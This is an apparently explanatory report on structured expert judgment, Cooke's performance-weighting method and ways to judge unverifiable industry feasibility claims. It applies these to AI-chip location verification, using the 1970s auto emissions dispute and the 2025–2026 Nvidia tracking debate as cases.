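Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the version for five percentiles, which has six intervals and five degrees of freedom.

Here are two experts who have each answered ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
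| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

For A, I = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105, so 2nI is about 2.1 and the score is 0.55. For B, I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751, so 2nI is about 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

B's ranges were much too narrow. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the answer, six or more misses in ten would happen only about once in 7,000 attempts. A's ranges may have been slightly too wide. The best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, which requires one miss on each side and four answers in each middle interval, so ranges that are too wide also lower the score.

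However, the difference between 0.55 and 0.83 means very little. Statisticians like to expect at least five observations in each interval, or at the very least one, but with ten seeds the expected number in each end interval is only half. Cooke says that ten seeds can reveal only large differences between experts. He considers this an acceptable compromise because the differences are usually large and longer tests would exhaust the panel.

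### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormously wide ranges most of the time, which would help nobody. The classical model therefore also scores how informative her answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. If the background is uniform, meaning that every value in this range starts out equally likely, the information score for that question is

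Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the fraction of the whole range that lies in the expert's interval i.

Suppose the range for a development time runs from 0 to 40 months. Expert A gives percentiles of 4, 12 and 28 months, so her intervals cover 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of the range and her information score is 0.29. Expert B gives 8, 13 and 18 months and scores 0.96. The true answer affects these scores only if it widens the range.

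The analyst averages each expert's information scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score. If the averages are also 0.29 for A and 0.96 for B, A's product is about 0.16 and B's is 0.0017. Dividing each product by their sum gives A 99% of the weight and B 1%. B is more than three times as informative, but this is outweighed by a calibration score 300 times lower. In the full method, the analyst usually also gives zero weight to anyone below a calibration cut-off, chosen to make the combined answer score best.

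Colson and Cooke describe a study of how invasive species affect the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. The experts' calibration scores varied from 0.45 to a few billionths, and the expert who gave the narrowest ranges had the lowest score. Only two experts received any weight, and their combined answer had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equally weighted average of all nine. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

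Such concentration is common. The Great Lakes study is one of 33 that Colson and Cooke analysed, and in 13 of them a single expert received all the weight. In a study of chips, this would be hard to defend if that expert worked for Nvidia, even if her score was excellent. Seed questions measure skill at stating uncertainty, and an engineer who answers ten neutral questions honestly may still slant her answer to one that affects her employer.

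Reputation appears to be a poor substitute for the test when deciding how much weight to give each expert. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched their years of experience and publication records but not their performance.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Only 87 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, while 233 scored lower. About a third scored below 0.0001. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 31 of the studies.

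That comparison uses the same seeds to choose the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison, in which performance weights did better in 44 of 45 studies. It also points out that the earlier comparison measured success with the same formula used to set the weights.

A fairer test sets the weights using some of the seed questions and judges them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews several such tests. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used a similar test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis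 to 40.

Cooke argues that testing his method by removing one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose two experts give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and their combined probability of tails falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The analyst then tests that forecast on the tail just removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32.

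Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. On the held-back questions, performance weights had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights, but their answers were about twice as informative. They did better overall because they gave narrower ranges, though these were somewhat less reliable. That might suit a company choosing between engineering designs more than a regulator who most fears an unpleasant surprise.

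The test also has limits that more calculation can't remove. If a study has ten seeds, holding back 20% leaves two questions to judge the result. None of the 33 studies has observations of the quantities it was meant to estimate. Cooke also invented the method and co-wrote much of the evidence for it, although other researchers have used the same data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites another objection, by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids.

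Asking experts for ranges may bring the largest gain. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on averaging their medians by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A team that can't find good seed questions can therefore still get most of this benefit with equal weights.

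### Seed questions about chips

A seed question should resemble the questions the study is trying to answer. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their answers don't predict how well they perform in their own field. The best seed questions usually come from data that will soon be available. The Great Lakes panel, for example, estimated figures that government agencies had not yet published.

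For a study of location checks or key extraction, a team could write seeds like these.

| Seed question | How the team gets the answer | Related question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will be the fastest of 20 round trips between two named data centres next Tuesday? | Rents a machine in each | How many servers a region needs | Says little about attackers |
| How long will a given rented GPU take on average to produce 100 attestation reports? | Runs the test after the interviews | Reply times | The designer's staff may already know |
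| How many flaws will a chip designer disclose in its GPU software next quarter? | Counts them in its bulletins | How often checks will need repair | Depends partly on disclosure policy |
| How many attempts will a laboratory need to run unsigned code on a specified older board? | Pays for the test or waits for one already planned | Cost of extracting a key | Expensive, and the newest chips may differ |
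| What share of one operator's GPUs will have a new firmware version after 90 days? | The operator agrees to report the total | How quickly a location feature would spread | One operator may be unusual |

The best seed questions would come from past cases of key extraction, with the time and money each one took. Few attacks on AI chips have published costs, and attackers who succeed in secret don't report them. Chip designers' internal test results and project schedules would also work very well, but designers keep these private, which is why the team turned to experts. If a designer did share such records, its own engineers might already know the answers, and the test would measure their access to documents instead of their judgement.

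Experts in different subjects also need different seeds. A network engineer who does well on round-trip times has not shown that she can judge how hard it is to attack a security processor, so the weights should not carry over. Ten seeds for each subject would make a long questionnaire. The ten also should not be similar questions, because the formula assumes that the seeds are independent, and one network fault could spoil all ten answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependence.

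Even so, the method is not foreign to security. Cooke's list of selected publications includes a 2012 study that quantified information-security risks.

### What an average can hide

Suppose twelve engineers estimate how long a location update would take. Six believe the existing attestation code can sign a number sent by a server, and give percentiles of 2, 3 and 4 months. The other six believe someone must write the signing code from scratch, and give 18, 24 and 30 months.

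If the analyst averages the percentiles, the panel's 90% range becomes 10 to 17 months, with a median of 13.5. Every engineer on the panel considers a result in that range very unlikely. If the analyst averages the probability distributions instead, the result has one hump around 3 months and another around 24. This represents the panel's views more accurately, but its mean is also 13.5 months, and a reader who sees only the mean would be just as badly misled. A 12-month deadline would be easy to meet in the first case and almost impossible in the second. The useful finding is that the answer depends on one fact about the firmware, which the designer could look up.

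Averaging experts' percentiles, a common practice, amounts to taking a harmonic mean of their probability densities. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with the numbers 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of about 0.10 and a harmonic mean of about 0.02. If two experts assign those densities to the same value, the harmonic mean nearly rules that value out because one of them does. The resulting ranges tend to be too narrow. In 18 of the 33 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the claim that the averaged percentiles were well calibrated.

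Another problem with averaging single best guesses is that experts' errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous mistakes are not especially rare (Cooke 2026, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*). Cooke's simulations show that averages of such errors may never settle on a stable value, however many experts a team adds.

Experts on a panel can also disagree because they have different attackers in mind. If the question is whether "an attacker" could extract a key within six months, an expert who pictures two graduate students might say 5%, and one who pictures a state laboratory might say 90%. Their average, 47.5%, is not an estimate for either attacker. The team should specify the attacker and ask again, separately for each of RAND's five classes if necessary.

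Averaging too early also distorts later calculations. Suppose that a thief must get past two defences, and that half the panel gives him a 10% chance against each while the other half gives him 90%. Averaging first gives 50% for each defence and 25% for both. Calculating each half's answer first gives 1% and 81%, which average to 41%. Morgan warns against using combined distributions in such calculations. He generally prefers to keep experts' judgements separate and show their range, especially if the experts rely on different models of how something works.

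### AI risk estimates from people and language models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. Most of the models combine how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. The team then estimated how each quantity would change if the attackers had AI systems able to solve progressively harder security problems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* had earlier tried this on one step, estimating the chance that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware.

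Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts used the IDEA protocol to give estimates for one model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They estimated each of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, making 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round, although the team skipped some steps that were already very likely to succeed without AI. Professional-standard forecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. When combining the results, the team took all the quantities in each simulation from the same expert, which avoids the distortion in the two-defences example.

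The experts differed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. This check shows how people respond to disagreement but doesn't measure calibration, since an expert who was confidently right while everyone else was wrong would score badly. The team acknowledges that the whole group might be far from the truth and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

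The other eight models would have required thousands more estimates, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware model, the team could compare the language model's estimates with the human panel's. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the language model's.

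The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. The agreement may be genuine, but five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. In some cases the model even estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system. A human expert reviewed its figures for implausible values, which helps catch absurd answers but is less useful against a consistent bias.

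The study had no seed questions, so this comparison does not show which panel was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which focuses on how to evaluate language models in this role, cites earlier work in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but had a positive bias. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the question.

Language models suit Cooke's kind of test because they can answer hundreds of seeds without fatigue. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of models. The weights helped when some models were unreliable and did not need many seeds, but simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong. For forecasts, the seeds would have to concern events after the models' training, because the answers to earlier ones might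 be in the training data.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought simulated experts might replace or supplement human experts, because few people understand both AI development and a particular kind of risk, and their time is expensive. The paper says simulated experts should follow a structured process such as Delphi, and that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

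Studies of AI chips face a lack of public information as well as a shortage of experts. A language model trained on public documents has no more access to Nvidia's unpublished firmware than an outside researcher does, so its estimate of the H100's fastest signing time would be a guess based on the same papers. The model could still help the team test draft questions before the interviews. If several simulated engineers interpret a question differently, the team can rewrite it before using an hour of a real engineer's time.

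## Weighing company statements that cannot be checked

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well, but it doesn't protect against a company that gains from a particular answer. When a chip designer tells officials "we cannot do this", the claim may be true, and outsiders often can't check it. They can still find out what the company means, consider how likely it would be to say the same thing if the claim were false, and look for conduct that contradicts the claim.

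### What "we cannot do this" may mean

"Infeasible" can stand for at least six claims. The table lists them for a location check on AI chips, each with a question that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Meaning | Example | Question to ask | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Timing cannot tell two neighbouring buildings apart over an ordinary network | What physical limit rules it out? | Published physics, measurements |
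| Impossible on chips already sold | Firmware updates cannot reach the circuit that signs messages | Could you do it on a chip you designed from scratch? | Design documents, a prototype |
| Too late | The feature would arrive in 2030 | If you started today, which product would have it first? | Schedules of similar past changes |
| Too costly | Testing would take fifty engineers a year | At what price would you sell it? | Project records, rivals' estimates |
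| Insecure | Thieves could use the feature to find or disable chips | What could an attacker do that he can't do now? | An outside security review |
| Unwelcome to customers | Foreign buyers would suspect spying | Would you object if all your competitors had to do it too? | Interviews with buyers, sales of similar products |

Each meaning calls for a different response from a regulator. If the feature is impossible only on chips already sold, the regulator can apply the rule to new ones. If the feature would be late, the regulator can move the deadline. If customers would switch to a competitor, a rule that binds all competitors removes much of the problem, although it may not cover foreign rivals.

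Companies don't always distinguish technical obstacles from commercial ones. A public letter may call a proposal "technically infeasible" and then argue mostly about cost. A researcher can look for the real obstacle by asking what the company would do if a customer offered a billion dollars for the feature. If it would deliver in a year, the obstacle is money or priorities. If it still couldn't deliver, the researcher can ask about physical limits and the chips already in use.

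When a company says "we cannot do this," the claim may not hold for other companies. A designer with an old security processor may be unable to do something that its rival does easily. It is worth asking the company to say in writing exactly what it means, because such an answer is harder to abandon later and easier for other engineers to dispute.

### Talk that nobody can verify

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a conversation in which one side knows a fact and can say anything without penalty, and the other side must act on what it hears. They showed that in equilibrium, when each side correctly anticipates how the other behaves, the informed side in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

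Suppose a feature could cost a company anything from $0 to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Officials want to know the true cost, and the company wants them to believe it is $10 million higher. If officials believed the company's figures, it would add $10 million to each one. Officials would learn to subtract that amount, the company would then add more, and its exact figures would soon be useless to them.

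Officials can still learn something from a less precise statement. Suppose the company can say only "under $30 million" or "over $30 million", and officials respond by estimating the middle of each range, $15 million or $65 million. If the true cost is $20 million, the company would like officials to believe $30 million. The estimate would be $15 million too low if it says "under" and $35 million too high if it says "over", so it tells the truth. The dividing line is $30 million because a company with exactly that cost wants officials to believe $40 million, which is halfway between the two estimates.

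In this example, a message with N ranges can work only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1, where b is the desired exaggeration as a share of the full range. If the desired exaggeration is $5 million, there can be at most three ranges, and if it is $10 million, at most two. At $25 million or more there can be only one, so officials learn nothing from the message. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

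The example assumes that the company wants to exaggerate only by a fixed amount, which is a favorable assumption about the company. A company that wants officials to drop a rule would like them to believe the highest possible cost, whatever the truth, so its unverifiable claims carry no information. The model also covers only a single conversation, and a company that will need officials' trust next year has more reason to be accurate. A researcher who hears "14 months" from a company with a stake in the answer should still probably read it as "more than a few months".

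### When silence counts against a company

A company could prove some facts by letting an independent laboratory inspect its test logs or try its firmware. The introduction to Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of such facts, where a company can withhold information but not lie, from models of unverifiable talk.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) made a related argument about sellers who can prove how good their products are. For a chip designer that opposes a rule requiring a feature, the unfavourable information is that the feature would be easy to build.

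Suppose a firmware change would take 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, all equally likely, and the designer knows which and can prove it. If officials took silence to mean the average, 15 months, a designer facing 18 or 24 months would publish its proof. Silence would then mean 6 or 12 months, an average of 9, so a designer facing 12 months would publish too. Only a designer that could finish in 6 months would stay silent, so officials would know that silence meant 6 months.

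This reasoning fails if disclosure does the company too much harm. Suppose publishing the test logs would help competitors, and this would hurt the company more than persuading officials that the job takes 10 months longer would help it. The 24-month designer would gain only 9 months by publishing, so even the company with the strongest case stays silent. A contract or export rule that forbids disclosure has the same effect.

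It also fails if officials doubt that the designer knows the answer. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the designer has studied the change. If it stays silent, it may not know the answer, or it may know that the answer is 6 or 12 months. Officials' best estimate after silence is 13 months, only 2 below the original 15, so a designer that knows it could finish in 12 months has no reason to say so.

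A researcher can test these excuses by offering a way to disclose less. If a company is worried about competitors, a trusted third party could report only whether the job would take more than a year. Refusing that offer is more suspicious than refusing to publish, though the company may still distrust the third party or fear setting a precedent.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

A company that lies to investors or under oath risks penalties if anyone finds out, so statements made in these settings deserve more weight than a press release, though they are not proof. The weight depends on how precise the statement is, because an executive risks little by swearing that a feature would be "challenging".

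A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker, is more credible than one that benefits the speaker. If an engineer who sells location software says that it cannot yet stop a determined smuggler, he is giving up sales, and he most likely says it because he believes it.

To judge whether an admission goes against the speaker's interest, the researcher has to identify that interest correctly. A chip designer that admits its products can report their location seems to weaken its case against a tracking rule, but it may hope the admission will persuade officials to allow more exports. An engineer who contradicts her employer may be about to join a competitor. Private admissions also carry less risk for a company than public ones, because the company can deny them.

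### A worked example with invented numbers

The effect of a company's statement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the company is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before the statement by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance (odds of 7 to 3) that a feature is feasible. A trade body then announces that it is infeasible. She thinks the trade body would be 90% likely to say so if the feature were infeasible, and 60% likely even if it were feasible. Later, she hears that a member company has privately admitted that the feature is feasible. She thinks such an admission would be 50% likely if the feature were feasible and 5% likely if it were not.

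| Evidence | Probability if feasible | Probability if infeasible | Likelihood ratio for "feasible" | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 70% |
| Trade body says "infeasible" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 61% |
| Private admission, accurately reported | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 94% |
| The same admission, if the report may be unreliable | 0.5 | 0.185 | 2.7 | 81% instead of 94% |

The trade body's announcement lowers the researcher's estimate by only nine percentage points because she expected it to object whether or not the feature was feasible. If she had been certain of an objection either way, the announcement would not have changed her estimate at all. Silence would have changed it more. With these figures, it would have raised her estimate to 90%, because silence has a probability of 0.4 if the feature is feasible and 0.1 if it is not.

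The last row allows for an unreliable report, since the person who passed on the admission may have misunderstood it or may be campaigning for the rule. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, and an unreliable report would appear half the time whether or not the feature is feasible. The probability of hearing the report if the feature is infeasible is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185.

This doubt also limits the estimate, which could rise only to 84% even if the company would never admit something false. Cutting the chance of an unreliable report from 30% to 10% would raise the estimate to 89%. Finding a second person who was in the room is therefore more useful than debating how sincere the company was.

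The least well supported number is the 0.6, the chance that the trade body would call a feasible feature infeasible. Researchers can't measure it for a new technology, but they can check how accurate the industry's past claims were.

### The carmakers who said they could not

The best-known American test arose under the Clean Air Act, as amended in 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from 1975 models by at least 90% from 1970 levels. The EPA could suspend the limits for one year if, among other conditions, a carmaker established that effective technology was not available. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints the main documents in the dispute, including the appeals court's opinion in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

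Officials had reason to be suspicious, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred the companies from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, writes that this created an "information vacuum", and describes how EPA used technical assessments and hearings to decide whether to suspend the emission standards.

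In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA, refused to suspend the limits. He had data on 500 test vehicles, but only one met the limits and none had run the 50,000 miles the law required. EPA therefore adjusted the companies' results to predict what their cars could do by 1975.

The court sent the decision back in February 1973. It held that the companies' tests were enough to suggest the technology wasn't available, and that EPA had to show its predictions were reliable. EPA had assumed that a Ford's emissions would fall by about a fifth between 4,000 and 50,000 miles, while the National Academy of Sciences had used a deterioration factor of 2.5. For General Motors, EPA had combined the company's engines with catalytic converters tested mainly on Fords.

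The court also compared the two possible mistakes. Refusing a suspension that the companies needed could disrupt an industry that supported about one American job in seven, while granting an unnecessary one would add relatively little pollution. An official who accepts this reasoning may grant a suspension without believing that the companies are probably right.

At new hearings in March 1973, every carmaker still said that the technology was not available, but their evidence was mixed. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles by then, and three met the limits. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of its converters failed, but one that had melted badly still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. When officials asked Ford what danger it feared from failed converters, Ford cited legal liability for cars that polluted too much.

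EPA now calculated that General Motors could meet the limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, and Chrysler with none. So Chrysler may have been right about its own cars, while General Motors was too pessimistic about its own.

The companies also predicted that installing converters on all new cars at once would stop production lines. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this, since they had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". But two suppliers of converter parts gave similar warnings, and the other suppliers didn't dispute that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Because a delay would cost the suppliers sales, he wrote that their testimony "has had weight with me". Suppliers might also have feared being blamed for a stoppage, but that fear was probably weaker than their interest in selling converters.

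In April 1973 he postponed the limits for a year and set weaker ones, which in practice required converters on new cars in California, about a tenth of the national market. General Motors put converters in nearly all its new cars within a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Auto Emission Testing and Standards*. Honda developed an engine that met the standards without a converter.

General Motors had therefore been too pessimistic about production. Nobody can say whether the industry could have met the original limits in 1975, because they never took effect that year. In 1977, at the carmakers' request, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. Cars first met the amended limits in 1981, with more advanced converters and on-board computers. The long delay could have resulted from real difficulty in meeting the limits or from successful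 lobbying.

Industry was plainly credible on one point. International Harvester argued that its light trucks could not meet the 1975 limits because engines that haul heavy loads run hotter and work harder. EPA did not dispute this, but argued that buyers could do without the trucks. The court ruled that Congress had never meant the limits to cover them.

### Predicted and actual costs

One famous dispute can't show how often such claims are wrong. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted costs of 28 rules with later estimates of their actual costs. The predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

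These predictions came from government agencies, so the comparison tests industry's claims only indirectly. But the agencies got most of their data from industry, as the same team's longer working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), explains. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, argues that companies have an incentive to overestimate the costs they report, and that agencies often can't verify the figures because they are confidential.

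Direct comparisons with industry's forecasts are rarer. The working paper cites a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, in which EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, though Harrington and colleagues doubt that the data were good enough for the purpose. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations ran as high as $1,500 per ton, while permits to emit a ton sold for about $150 in the late 1990s.

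This is partly because companies found cheaper methods once they had to look. Within a year of a rule on vinyl chloride, a plastics ingredient that harms workers, a company was selling a process that cut exposure and improved production. In another case, officials had an estimate that a strict limit on a pesticide residue would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and destroyed only three.

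A prediction can also be right at the time and look wrong later. If companies protest, win a delay, and use the time to develop a cheaper alternative, the final cost will be low, even though immediate compliance might have cost about as much as they said. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the replacement of ozone-destroying refrigerants may have followed this pattern.

A rule's total cost can also be low because many companies don't fully comply. This was the main reason an early rule on coke ovens, which prepare coal for steelmaking, cost far less than expected. But Harrington and colleagues found that EPA and the workplace-safety agency OSHA underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. The agencies consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies choose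 the cheapest method.

Regulators were sometimes too hopeful about technology. OSHA expected lead smelters to protect workers with new processes. Years later, the only American smelter using one of these processes had gone bankrupt, another process was still "on the horizon", and companies were relying on respirators. In EPA's car inspection programme, repairs cost slightly more than predicted and reduced emissions far less.

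The sample also leaves out proposals that officials abandoned because companies persuaded them that compliance was impossible. Some of those companies were surely right, but there are no later cost figures to confirm it. The record therefore justifies some scepticism about high cost estimates, particularly if a rule would let companies choose their own method. It gives much less reason to doubt a claim that a particular chip cannot do a particular thing.

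### Practical checks

Intelligence services grade a source and its information separately. NATO's system uses a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility, where F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment. Separate grades help because the reliability of a source doesn't always match the quality of its information. An excellent firmware engineer may repeat a rumour about another department, while an anonymous post may describe a command that anyone can try on a rented GPU. Once somebody has tried the command, the identity of the post's author hardly matters.

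The team should grade each person in the chain of a second-hand statement. If an official describes what a company's engineer told him, the team should judge how well placed the engineer was to know, whether the official understood her, and whether he has his own reasons for repeating it. A written record made the same day would help with these judgments.

A second statement adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. If a second trade body also declared the feature in the worked example infeasible, treating its statement as independent would lower the estimate from 61% to 51%. But if it had copied the first body's press release, the estimate should stay at 61%. Asking each body how it knows often reveals a shared source. Better confirmation comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement, a manual or a competitor's product.

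RAND's rule that evidence overrides opinion suits company statements too, but a working demonstration refutes only "impossible", not "too costly" or "insecure".

A company's actions can also help in judging its claims, even if they fall short of a demonstration, as long as they cost the company something. By March 1973 the carmakers had committed money to factories and tools to put converters on all 1975 cars, while telling EPA that they couldn't do it in time. This showed they took the possibility seriously, but it didn't prove they were lying, since a prudent company prepares for a deadline even if it doubts it can meet it. For a chip designer, useful signs would include a shipped feature that performs most of the task, or a contract that promises it to a customer. A patent is weaker evidence, because companies patent many things they never build.

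Advocates, vendors and rivals deserve the same scrutiny as companies that oppose a rule. In a hypothetical case, a vendor might have a 95% chance of calling its location software "ready" if it is and a 70% chance if it isn't. The claim would then raise a reader's estimate that the software is ready from 70% to only 76%. A rival may also profit from a rule. DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes for the refrigerants that governments were phasing out, so it may have seen the ban as a chance to gain market share.

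People who want a project to go ahead tend to make it look cheap. The 1999 working paper by Harrington and colleagues cites a study of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials grossly overestimated the number of passengers and underestimated the cost. A campaigner for a location check may also underestimate its cost without being dishonest, by counting the software but forgetting the staff who would investigate the alarms.

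Researchers can introduce a similar bias even when every source is honest. Suppose five vendors each estimate the cost of the same system, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20%. A team that uses the lowest estimate, reasoning that somebody could do the job for that price, will be about 23% too low on average.

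## Can Nvidia locate its chips? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. By the end of November 2026, it was telling cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to use its tool for verifying where their chips are. Both statements could be true, because a chip is much easier to locate when its owner cooperates than when its owner is hiding it. People on both sides of the dispute often didn't say which kind of owner they meant.

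### A congressman's claim and a company's denial

On 5 May 2025, Reuters reported in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing legislation to verify where AI chips go after they are sold. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips.

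Reuters added that independent technical experts agreed, but did not say how many it had asked. The only outside expert it names is Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist was independent of Nvidia, but he had co-written the 2024 CNAS paper that proposed location checks. He also claimed less than Foster. He said that tracking would give a general, country-level location, but not that anyone could find a smuggled chip. He said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could then separate chips that smugglers had very probably not touched from chips worth investigating.

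The article's most useful evidence came from two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said that Google already tracks its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres for security. Google did not respond to Reuters. If the two sources were right, location checks already worked on a large scale, but only for a company checking its own chips in its own data centres.

Nvidia declined to comment for the article, which noted that the company had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. That claim could have meant that tracking was impossible, that an owner could refuse it, or that Nvidia had not built a tracking system.

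Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also denied that there was much to track. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said on a trip to Taiwan that year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In August, Marketplace (2025) reported Nvidia's view that building big data centres with stolen chips was not technically or economically feasible. This was also a feasibility claim, about what smugglers could do, and it now looks wrong. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain, but even a tenth of that number would fill a big data centre.

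### The trade associations' letter and the "kill switches"

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster joined Representative Bill Huizenga and others to introduce a House version. The bill gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply but did not prescribe a tracking method. Joseph Hoefer argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the proposal was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. Other critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

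Supporters replied that no such change was necessary. Transformer reports that James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute pointed to Nvidia documents showing that the necessary key is already in the processors, and that IAPS estimated the work could take as little as six months. The two sides were estimating different projects. A new circuit could easily take three years and a firmware update six months, so 180 days would be impossible for the circuit and very tight for the update. The article relies on Petrie, and Transformer discloses that his employer is a donor to its publisher.

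In July, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology lobby group TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They said the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", but didn't say that tracking was impossible. They asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. The request was sensible, even though opponents of a rule often ask for a study to cause delay, because nobody outside the companies knew how often honest owners' chips would fail a check. The June 2026 version of the bill partly met the request by requiring the Commerce Department to complete a feasibility study before it writes any rules.

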